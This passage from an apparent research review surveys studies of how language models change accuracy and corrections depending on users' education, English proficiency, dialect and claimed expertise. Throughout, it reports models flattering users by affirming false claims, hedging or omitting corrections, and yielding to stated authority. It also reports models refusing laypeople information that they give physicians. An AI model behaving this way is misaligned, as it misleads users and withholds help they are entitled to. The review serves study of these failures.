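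A model may also react to a mismatch between the user and the question. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed descriptions of users before factual questions. Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller relative of Opus, correctly answered 40% of a set of biomedical questions with no description, 48% when the user described was likely to ask the question, and 18% when the user was chosen at random, such as an aspiring shipbroker. Claude's remark about fishing and folk music suggests that Opus had the same problem. But a mismatch of interests can't explain the whole education gap, because the pairs in the first table had identical interests. Claude also did well on SciQ for American and Chinese PhD students in computational linguistics, who have no obvious reason to ask about school science.

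Sometimes the model seems to have treated the biography as a role to play. Asked how to beat inflation, Claude answered as a villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Akpinar and colleagues found the same confusion in 35 of 2,000 cases where a mismatched description had changed whether the answer was correct. Far more often (868 cases), the model responded that it didn't know the answer to a question it answered correctly without the description. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put the question directly after the biography without stating that the biography described the user, so the prompt could easily be misread as a request for role-play. This makes the broken English in the model's answers look less like a judgement of the user, though a real user with that background would probably still find it insulting.

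The multiple-choice format also means the study doesn't measure whether models correct users' mistakes. A user who asks what antibiotics do for flu hasn't claimed anything, so the model has nothing to correct, though a wrong answer still misinforms the user. Claude's tone was visible mainly when it didn't follow the instruction to give only an answer choice.

### Newer models and stored memory

I found no study that reruns these biographies on models from 2025 or 2026. Several later studies are similar, but each also changes the cue or the outcome measured.

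Akpinar and colleagues varied the user's apparent reading level through descriptions written in fluent English. On the biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 31.0% for users with a basic reading level and 40.8% for advanced readers. For the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was only about one point on those questions, but five points on a set of very hard science questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores barely changed on any of the five tests. All these models date from 2024, and some of the basic readers sound like children ("a young student"), for whom a model might reasonably simplify its answers. Claude 3 Sonnet is also the model that did much worse when Reusens and colleagues labelled users as non-native. Some of the largest drops in this literature therefore come from one family of models, released in early 2024, and may be due in large part to how Anthropic trained that family.

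Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested how stored memory about a user affects 15 models, including some from 2025. They gave each model the profile of an advantaged or a disadvantaged user, then asked which emotion a person in a short scenario would most likely feel. Six models were significantly less accurate for disadvantaged users, and one was more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one, so most of the drop came from having any profile. The profiles also combined money, family background and social connections, so the study can't isolate the effect of schooling.

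The most recent evidence is more reassuring about schooling and language. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) asked five models for advice on 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a petrol generator during a power cut, and counted the answers that left out a critical point, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. The models were given a few stored facts about the user and, in some tests, an additional note about the user's background. When the note said that English was the user's second language, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out a critical point 8 percentage points more often (95% interval 1 to 15). The other four models showed increases of at most 5 points, which could have been chance. The same was true of all five models when the note said that the user had left school at 15. Gemini's 8-point increase may be unrelated to English, because three irrelevant notes raised its rate by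 12 points.

Notes about feelings and preferences had larger effects. Compared with irrelevant notes, a note that the user was anxious and "not good with numbers" raised omissions by 7 to 12 points in three of the five models. A note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" raised them in all five, and in Gemini the rate rose from 16% to 64%. An English learner might well ask for simple answers, and a chatbot that stored the request could leave out warnings even if the user's language background did not affect its answers.

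An answer can omit a warning and still be accurate, so the two studies measure different things, and Cahyono's results don't overturn those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. All five models Cahyono tested are inexpensive, and with only one answer per scenario for each background note, the test could have missed small effects. Still, the results suggest that a plain statement about schooling or English affects newer models much less than the caricatures affected Claude 3 Opus.

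Other recent studies state the user's profession, which signals expertise. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that models would give a doctor a schedule for tapering off a drug but refuse to give it to a patient. On actions where helping conflicts with safety rules, models included the needed information 13.1 percentage points less often for laypeople than for physicians. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect with written cues. Questions worded to suggest low health literacy got less complete answers, but models did not refuse them.

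A user who seems to lack expertise may get less information from a model but be corrected more often. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models agreed with false medical claims more often when the user was a physician. In conversations of several turns, the odds of agreement were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, so a model that agreed with laypeople's false claims 5% of the time would agree with physicians' about 12% of the time.

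## Accuracy when only the writing differs

Most people never tell a chatbot how long they stayed in school or how good their English is, so the model can infer these only from their writing. Reusens and colleagues tested something close to this situation. They had native and non-native speakers write prompts, and in one part of the study they gave models those prompts with no information about who wrote them.

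The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The objective tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, have one right answer. In the review task, the model had to work out what rating the writer of a food review intended.

| Model | Objective tasks, native | Objective tasks, non-native | Reviews, native | Reviews, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 81 | 76 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 93 | 77 | 84 |
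| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 | 87 | 77 | 79 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 75 | 79 |

On the objective tasks, the models' accuracy was at most about one point lower for non-native writers. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, although Sonnet's rounded scores are the same for both groups. On the reviews, the models were more accurate for non-native writers, because they often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. About 60% of GPT-4o's wrong guesses for native speakers were too high, compared with 50% for non-native speakers.

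All five models also scored higher for non-native writers on tasks such as paraphrasing and writing articles, but these scores have little to do with accuracy because the researchers measured how similar each reply was to the model's reply to the original prompt. This method favours writers who stay close to the original wording, as the non-native speakers did when paraphrasing.

Since most of the participants had advanced English, the study shows only that such people lose very little.

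### Which parts of fluency matter

Zhou and colleagues built a dataset called FABLE to find out which weaknesses in a prompt disadvantage the writer most. It contains 190,911 English versions of real requests for help with writing, such as drafting an email. The requests came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and Qwen3-32B, a language model, translated each Chinese request into English several times. The model's instructions set a level from 1 to 4 for each of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics. One translation at the lowest level begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

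Then 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered the same sample of 5,000 prompts. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 5. This judge saw a clean translation of the request in place of the prompt that the model had answered, so clumsy English in the prompt could not put the judge off. The researchers then fitted this equation:

$$\text{quality}=a+b_1\,\text{content}+b_2\,\text{vocabulary}+b_3\,\text{grammar}+b_4\,\text{mechanics}+b_5\log_{10}(\text{size})+\text{controls}$$

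Quality is the quality of the reply, the four fluency scores rate the prompt, and size is the size of the model. The controls include prompt and reply length. Each coefficient from b₁ to b₄ is the change in quality when one score rises by a point and everything else stays the same. The researchers left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other scores.

The four fluency coefficients lie between 0.04 and 0.14, with content and mechanics near the top of the range. By this measure, a writer who is one point weaker on all four dimensions loses roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, more than the about 0.21 points lost by using a model a tenth of the size.

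The judging method probably inflates the penalty for weak content, because the judge grades the reply to a vague request against a clean version of the request that the model never received. The results for mechanics are better evidence of a penalty for poor English, because a misspelled request can still contain every detail.

The models copied few spelling mistakes or other surface errors into their replies, but prompts with poor organisation or a narrow vocabulary drew replies with the same faults. Someone who uses a chatbot to make up for limited English could therefore get an email that is perfectly spelled but badly organised. The finding on organisation and vocabulary comes from only three fairly small models, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

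The same three models answered pairs of prompts that came from different users but asked for nearly the same thing. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics again went with better replies, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse replies. Writers who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate in a regression. The researchers dropped organisation from the main analysis for this reason but kept it here, so the individual coefficients are less reliable. The grammar result therefore doesn't show that bad grammar helps, and the safer conclusion is that grammar alone matters little.

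FABLE also provides little evidence about accuracy. The judge graded each reply's accuracy separately, but the analysis uses the overall grade, which also reflects qualities such as helpfulness and creativity. Those grades match human judgment only roughly. On 100 replies, their correlation with the average grades of two human raters was 0.55.

### Learner English on factual questions

Lee and colleagues converted several tests into learner English and dialects, including TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. Of these tests, it is the closest to the flu claim, although its questions ask about misconceptions rather than assert them. The table compares it with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. "Learner" means basic learner English, averaged over ten first languages, and AAE is African American English.

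| Model | TruthfulQA, original | AAE | Learner | GSM8K, original | AAE | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.4 | 77.2 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
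| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4 | 70.1 | 62.8 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 71.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.1 | 73.7 | 66.7 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 76.5 |

African American English made little difference to accuracy on TruthfulQA or GSM8K, and three of the seven models did slightly better with it on TruthfulQA. Basic learner English lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points on TruthfulQA and 16 to 21 on GSM8K.

Part of the GSM8K loss probably comes from the conversion to learner English, which seems to have removed a number or a comparison from many of the problems, so that no model could solve them. Six of the seven models scored within two points of each other, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.7%, the same as the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. If learner English had only made the problems harder to read, stronger models should have done better. The TruthfulQA scores are more spread out, so those losses may better reflect how the models handle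 learner English. But the conversion also replaces difficult words with easier ones, which can make a question unclear when its answer depends on exact wording.

Two other studies found smaller effects of poor grammar. In the translation tests described earlier, Schmidtová and colleagues found no significant loss from beginners' phrasing. The errors that did harm mainly made models add unwanted text or translate into the wrong language. The choice among four expert-written instructions usually mattered more than the errors did. This is encouraging for learners who can copy a good prompt, but few people have an expert prompt for everyday questions, such as one about flu.

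The other study, *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), tests a much newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, by rewording requests to an email assistant that runs on it. In one test, the assistant answered 400 questions about a person's emails. Its accuracy was 92.8% with the original wording and 1.8 points lower with ungrammatical wording, a drop that could be due to chance. A second model had checked that each reworded question still asked for exactly the same information, and two of the researchers agreed completely on this when they labelled a sample of 120. A change in the questions' meaning is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop than in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

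### Reasoning in dialect

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) did the most careful rewriting of test questions into a dialect, in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewritten problems sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no essential information was missing.

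The average share of problems solved across all the models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 81.0%, and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, from 89.2% to 86.6%. Only Llama-3-8B showed no significant drop, and it solved fewer than half of the problems in either version.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop comes from 240 planning problems, which involve working out how long a set of partly overlapping steps will take. Its score on these fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, while on the other kinds of problem it lost between 0.3 and 5 points. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss on the planning problems shrank to 10 points, and its overall loss to about 4. But this instruction widened the gap for the older GPT-4 from 6.7 to 11.5 points. Asking models to rephrase the problem in standard English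 before solving it didn't close the gap either.

Unpredictable text does not fully explain why the models do worse on dialect. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard English versions until the text was as unpredictable to the models as the dialect was. The two larger models they tested this way still did better on the misspelled text than on the dialect. Accuracy also fell less when fixed grammatical rules were used to rewrite the text than when speakers rewrote it. One reason may be that speakers changed whole phrases as well as grammar, for example writing "wrap it up" where the original said to encode the answer. Some of these changes could confuse human readers too. GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and missed that it specified the function's name.

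The gap persists in newer models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave a modified version of the same problems to models including GPT-5.5 and members of the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Every family did worse in African American English, regardless of model size. Each condition had only about 300 problems, so the consistent direction of the gap is more informative than any single model's score.

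The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers produce the dialect. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a model convert questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into African American English, following a list of 11 grammatical features. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science and from 80.4% to 68.7% on the humanities, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logic puzzles from outside MMLU. Across their seven models, the losses on MMLU ranged from 4 to 15 points. Lee and colleagues also converted MMLU into African American English, but none of the models they tested lost more than two points, and one gained a point.

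The two studies tested different models, but differences in how they converted the questions probably explain much of the contrast in results. Lee and colleagues changed only about two features per question and left some questions untouched, so their test may be too mild. Zhou, Wan and colleagues' heavier conversion may have damaged some questions. When they converted the questions back into standard English, 93.7% still meant the same as the originals. If the conversion into dialect made even half of the rest unanswerable, that would explain two or three points of the drop, but not 14.

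Chen and colleagues also tested the email assistant with questions rewritten by rule into Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian or Black South African English. The accuracy of gpt-5.6-terra fell by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points. It had answered only about 7% of the original questions wrongly, so it gave roughly a third to a half more wrong answers. The rewrites used every applicable dialect feature at full strength, which few people would do in an email, so real users may see smaller losses.

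### Indirect, formal and uncertain wording

Other features of writing can matter more than correct grammar. Chen and colleagues also tested requests that hint at what the user wants, such as "I'm not sure Anna ever got the report", and requests in formal English. They used the email questions and two tests in which the assistant had to use tools, for example to send a message. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

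| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Indirect wording did more harm than bad grammar on all three tests. Indirect and formal requests mostly led the assistant to leave out actions it should have taken, but it did not take wrong actions significantly more often. A learner who knows English mainly from textbooks, and writes stiffly to be polite, could be hurt more by the formality than by the mistakes. The exact figures are uncertain because ToolTalk has only 50 conversations. The researchers also did not adjust their significance tests for the large number of comparisons, so a few of the significant results could be due to chance.

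*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts and asked models for treatment recommendations. The recommendations became less accurate when messages contained typos, extra white space, or uncertain, dramatic or informal language, according to Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

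Some of these changes matter more to a doctor than others. Extra white space gives no information about an illness. But a patient who writes "I think I might have had a fever" has given weaker evidence than one who writes "I had a fever", and a good doctor might ask another question before recommending anything. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is a useful comparison because it also records how human clinicians respond to changes of gender, style and format in clinical texts. If clinicians change their advice in the same way as a model, the new wording may have altered the information as well as the style.

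### What people wrote earlier in the conversation

A user's writing can also reach the model through earlier messages. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real conversations before questions whose answers should not depend on who asks. The 8,011 conversations came from 1,396 people who had reported their age, education, ethnicity and other traits. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer the salary questions with a number and the others with yes or no.

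The researchers called a model sensitive to a trait on a given question if its answers differed significantly between groups. Llama 3 was sensitive to whether the user was Black or White on almost half of the medical questions. The researchers measured the probability that the model would say yes, and with thousands of conversations for each question, even a tiny shift in that probability can be significant without the answer changing from yes to no. For medicine and law, they had also picked the versions of each question on which the model was least certain, where small influences have the most effect. The size of the effect is easiest to judge in the salary questions, where the largest average gap between groups was just over $400 a year.

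The researchers give the results for education only in charts. The chart for legal questions runs from about −0.04 to 0.04 in log odds. A shift of 0.04 would change the probability of a yes by one percentage point on a question where the model is evenly split. The comparison by education also doesn't control for age, which had some of the largest effects in the study, so some of the apparent effect of education could come from older people having had less schooling. The researchers did not analyse English proficiency.

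Kearney and colleagues measured whether different groups got the same answer, not whether the answer was right. This matters for the questions about government benefits, where each benefit has one question describing someone who qualifies and another describing someone who doesn't. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified. That could mean more wrong answers for women who do qualify, but also fewer for women who don't.

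The subject of conversation is probably the most serious confound. Many of the conversations were about the user's values or a controversial subject, and different groups may have chosen different subjects. If older users discussed religion more often, for example, a model might lean conservative on the next question because of the subject rather than any cue to their age. The researchers controlled for the broad type of conversation, but not for its subject. Some users may also have stated their age or ethnicity outright, in which case the model could have responded to that statement rather than to how they wrote. The two models were biased in similar directions on medical and political questions but in opposite directions on legal ones, so users can't expect the same pattern from every chatbot.

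### How the sizes compare

The next table puts the accuracy results on one scale. A drop of five points means five more failures in every hundred questions, although the tests differ in difficulty. The table leaves out FABLE and the study by Kearney and colleagues because neither measures correct answers.

| Writing | Test | Source | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced non-native English, real writers | Objective tasks | Reusens and colleagues | −1 to 0 |
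| Basic learner English, simulated | TruthfulQA | Lee and colleagues | −11 to −5 |
| Ungrammatical English, simulated | Email questions | Chen and colleagues | −2 (could be chance) |
| African American English, written by speakers | Reasoning problems | Lin and colleagues | −12 to −1 |
| African American English, light conversion | MMLU | Lee and colleagues | −2 to +1 |
| African American English, heavier conversion | MMLU | Zhou, Wan and colleagues | −15 to −4 |
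| Four other dialects, simulated | Email questions | Chen and colleagues | −4 to −3 |

For learners, the evidence for little or no accuracy gap comes mainly from people with advanced English and from tests of grammar alone. The large drops in accuracy come from tests with simulated beginners, some of which contained broken questions. The two results are compatible, since accuracy probably drops more for beginners than for advanced speakers.

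The evidence of a real gap is stronger for dialect, because models were still considerably less accurate on problems that speakers had rewritten and checked. But those problems require several steps of reasoning, and models often fail them even in standard English. Accuracy barely dropped on the lightly converted tests of short factual questions in African American English. A speaker of the dialect who asks whether antibiotics cure flu may therefore get the same facts as anyone else, even if the model's tone differs.

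## How often and how directly models correct false claims

Accuracy tests ask a question and score the answer. But someone who believes that antibiotics cure flu may never ask whether they do, and is more likely to mention the belief while asking something else, such as what to buy at the pharmacy. A model can answer that question without addressing the mistake. To test for this, researchers need prompts that state false claims instead of asking about them, and a way to tell whether the reply addresses those claims.

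### Building a false-claim test

Exam questions are a convenient source of false claims because the answer key shows which options are wrong. For example, an invented item might read "Antibiotics are an effective treatment for ___", with the options influenza, measles, the common cold and strep throat. Filling the blank with each option gives three false statements and one true one, since strep throat is a bacterial infection. Some items don't convert into clearly true or false statements. An option such as "A and C only" means nothing by itself, and if a question asks which cause is most likely, the wrong options may be unlikely without being false.

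Next, the tester asks the model to verify each statement, for example with "Is the following statement true?" This gives a baseline for what the model can recognise as false when someone asks directly. The tester then puts the same statements into ordinary requests, such as "I have flu. Antibiotics are an effective treatment for influenza. What else should I buy at the pharmacy?" The pushback gap is the drop between the two:

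$$\text{gap}=P(\text{pushback}\mid\text{verify})-P(\text{pushback}\mid\text{request})$$

Here P is the share of replies to false statements that contain any pushback. A model that pushes back on 90% of false statements when asked to verify them, and on 60% when they appear inside requests, has a gap of 30 percentage points. Without the verification baseline, a model that lacks the relevant fact would look the same as one that has the fact and doesn't mention it. The test also needs true statements, because a model that objected to everything would have no gap, and only its objections to true statements would reveal the problem.

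The gap is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model failed to correct a particular statement that it was able to reject. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter rule and analyses only cases in which the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt. In the flu test, this would mean dropping every claim that the model fails to reject when verifying it. The rule makes the result easier to interpret, but it removes the harder claims, on which users may need the most help.

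The tester must also decide how to score a reply that both agrees and corrects. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) call for one label per reply, based on its dominant part. Under these instructions, a reply that opens with "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong often counts as sycophancy. This rule is defensible, but it puts such a reply in the same category as one that simply confirms the claim. Labelling each phrase separately preserves the difference.

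### False exam statements in ordinary requests

The most detailed test of this kind is *Pushback in a Haystack*. The researchers converted 1,756 items from a translated version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, into statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. To keep costs down, they ran the models on 179 items per language, which gave 537 false and 179 true statements. The team's Hindi speakers found that the official Hindi version read like an archaic machine translation, so the team replaced it with a new one by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

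Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied to the statements. In the ordinary requests, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers on it. Many of the prompts credited the statement to a source, such as a textbook, a friend or the internet.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then labelled the phrases in each reply as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. To check its labels, two native speakers of each language labelled 200 lines of the replies. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 to 0.89 between the two native speakers, and 0.67 (Yoruba) to 0.78 (English) between Gemini and the native speakers. Outside English, the agreement between native speakers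 is probably somewhat inflated, because both started from the same suggested labels, which the lead annotator had made using an English translation.

Gemini was worst at spotting indirect pushback, with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.69, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for explicit refutation. The counts of explicit refutation are therefore more reliable than the counts of indirect pushback.

The labels cover only phrases that comment on the user's statement. A reply that only gives the correct fact doesn't count as pushback, because non-experts could not reliably spot contradictions in technical text. For example, "Doctors usually recommend rest and fluids for flu" would not count, although an alert reader might notice that antibiotics are missing. The study may therefore understate how often replies contain the information needed to correct the mistake, but it is a reasonable measure of how often they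 explicitly mention it.

Models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the ordinary requests, so about a third of the replies contained no phrase that challenged the false statement. In 29.4% of all replies, models mixed pushback with affirmation, which leaves only about 36% that pushed back without affirming the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1% of its replies. Mixed replies usually affirmed first, and some affirmed again at the end. Typically, fewer than half of the replies with pushback explicitly refuted the statement.

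The two Qwen 3.5 models had the smallest pushback gaps, meaning they challenged false statements inside requests almost as often as when asked to verify them. Their reasoning nearly always includes the word "wait", and starting other models' replies with "Wait a minute" can also increase pushback. But the Qwen models still hedged and affirmed more in requests than when verifying, so a small gap doesn't show that a model points out the problem clearly.

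Models differed across languages more in how directly they pushed back than in whether they did. When they pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they usually did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models explicitly refuted claims less often in all three languages than in English. Five of the seven gave the most praise in Hindi, which surprised the researchers because sociolinguists describe compliments as more common in American English than in South Asian cultures.

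These patterns held when the researchers moved the statement elsewhere in the prompt, and when they switched off reasoning in the models that allowed it. They may not hold for everyday health claims, because the statements came from academic exams and a request for search terms gives little sign that anyone will act on the mistake. A model might be more likely to correct a user who is already taking the wrong medicine.

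*When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) asked models to describe texts that it attributed to the wrong author, and the models tended to do so without mentioning the error. They mentioned it more often when the supposed author was a public figure than when it was a poet. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from online forums for unpopular opinions and personal disputes, and found that models hedged more when they disagreed with the user and sounded more certain when they agreed. A reader who judges a reply by how confident it sounds would therefore find the agreement more convincing than the correction.

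### What readers take from a correction

An experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* shows why directness matters. Its 300 readers were first-language speakers of English, German or Chinese, with 100 in each group. The researchers told readers that the task was to pick out good search terms from a model's reply, so that they would not focus on whether the statement it addressed was true. They randomly assigned each reader to one of four kinds of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Each reader saw five replies and rated the statement's accuracy before and after each one.

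The table shows how often readers rated the false statement as somewhat or very inaccurate afterwards.

| Readers | After indirect pushback alone | After explicit refutation |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German speakers | 28.6% | 43.8% |

In both groups, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even then, in more than half of the ratings, people did not judge the false statement inaccurate. One likely reason is that the models' replies are long. Replies to the ordinary requests averaged almost 47 lines, with pushback in only two or three. The experiment may understate the problem, since the researchers avoided very long replies and chose ones where the relevant phrases appeared in the first fifth of the text.

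Cultural expectations about polite disagreement may explain why only affirmation followed by indirect pushback worked for the Chinese speakers. But these readers were also more educated than the others and read about partly different topics. The 100 readers in each language were split across four conditions, so each condition had only about 25. I would want to see this result repeated before concluding that Chinese speakers need softer corrections.

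The experiment also does not show how learners of English read hedges, because everyone rated text in their first language. A learner might know the word "false" but not understand "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". But a learner who reads slowly and carefully might notice a qualification that a fluent reader skims over. The German and Chinese speakers could presumably read some English, since everyone's instructions were in English, so showing them the English replies as well would have been a simple way to test this. If learners do miss hedges more often than fluent readers, a model that sends everyone the same indirect correction would leave learners worse informed.

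### Students, professors and other signs of authority

*Pushback in a Haystack* found signs that, among the replies that pushed back, students got explicit refutations more often than professors did. We would expect the opposite if models went easier on users with low status.

But the student and the professor make different requests, which could explain this. The student could lose marks in an exam by repeating a false statement, which is an obvious reason to flag it. The professor asks for academic papers, and phrases such as "others argue", which count as indirect pushback, are natural in a list of papers. Some of the professors also credit the statement to their own research, so a model could take it for a new finding. The comparison also leaves out replies with no pushback, so if models let different statements pass for students than for professors, the remaining replies are not about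 the same mistakes. A better test would have both users make the same request, such as for three good articles on the topic, and count refutations among all replies.

Results from other studies depend on how the prompt conveys authority. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. The rate differed little between beginner, intermediate and advanced users, by at most 4.4% for any one model.

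By contrast, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that the stated expertise of the person had a very large effect. They gave three small models questions from medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that someone thought the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect, and hints from more senior trainees had effects in between.

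Joswin and colleagues stress that their hint came after the question, whereas the other study put the information about authority first. The kind of authority probably also matters, since "physician" is a specific credential directly relevant to a medical question, while "advanced" is vague. Joswin and colleagues' hint also described a third person rather than the user, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the study of false medical claims discussed earlier found more agreement with users who were physicians.

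The effect also varies by model. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) had users object to models' answers to economics questions, either neutrally, assertively or as experts in the field. Models generally gave way more often as the user's authority increased. Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B gave way more often to authority even when they were confident in their answers. In GPT-5.4, authority only changed how sharply the rate of giving way rose as the model became less certain.

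A future test could separate these kinds of authority. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varies the user's expertise, the source of the claim and whether the user defers to the AI. Some of its prompts present the user as an expert in an unrelated field, which helps show whether a model responds to relevant knowledge or to status in general.

If anything, these studies suggest that models would correct learners of English more. But this holds only if models treat poor English as a sign of low expertise, which none of the studies tested. Even if models do, poor English as a cue is probably closer to a vague label such as "beginner" than to a medical licence, so the effect could be small.

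### Sycophancy in different languages

Several studies have tested whether models are more sycophantic outside English, and their results conflict, partly because they measure different behaviours.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, ran the largest comparison, with 38 languages and six open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt that expressed an opinion, along with two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They did not have the models write anything. Instead, they scored each reply by how probable the model found it:

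$$\text{score}=\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_N}{N}$$

Here N is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) in the reply, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gives each token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by N keeps replies from scoring lower just because they are longer. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the researchers counted the case as sycophantic. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic cases for 19 languages with plenty of training text (such as Spanish and Arabic), 14 with less (such as Hindi and Tamil), and five with almost none (such as Khmer and Lao).

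| Model | Plenty of text | Less text | Almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Every model preferred the agreeing reply most often in the languages with almost no training text. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of safety training, but the models may simply not have understood the replies. A model that couldn't understand either reply would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. Some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is more than random choice would produce, but even that could have an irrelevant cause, such as stock phrases that make the refusals less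 probable. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which were built to handle more languages, did about as well in the middle group as in the first, which suggests that training helps.

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026), a smaller study, found differences even among widely used languages. It tested three models from 2024 in six languages, using 353 opinions on topics such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 21% and 3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most in French and Chinese (43% each) and least in Portuguese (2%). But every prompt attributed the opinion to a friend of the user and asked for the model's position, and the study didn't include a neutral version of the questions for comparison. A model that agreed more in Arabic may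 therefore express different views in Arabic rather than be more sycophantic.

Evidence that models correct false claims more often in Hindi than in English is weaker than it first appears. In *Safer in Translation?*, Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) translated 500 questions that assume a false belief about cancer into five Indian languages. GPT-4o fully corrected the belief in 84.5% of the Hindi questions, against 5.8% in English. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites the study as a case of more correction in Hindi. However, the English figure comes from an earlier study with a somewhat different set of questions, and Palnitkar and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable. The original questions were also designed to make models fail, and translation may have made them easier. Both problems make it hard to attribute the difference of almost 80 points to language alone.

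The comparison among the five Indian languages is sounder because the questions and scoring method were the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 47.5% of the false beliefs in Hindi but only 10.0% in Tamil. The newer GPT-4o corrected 78.0% to 85.6% across all five languages. Differences between languages can therefore shrink greatly as models improve.

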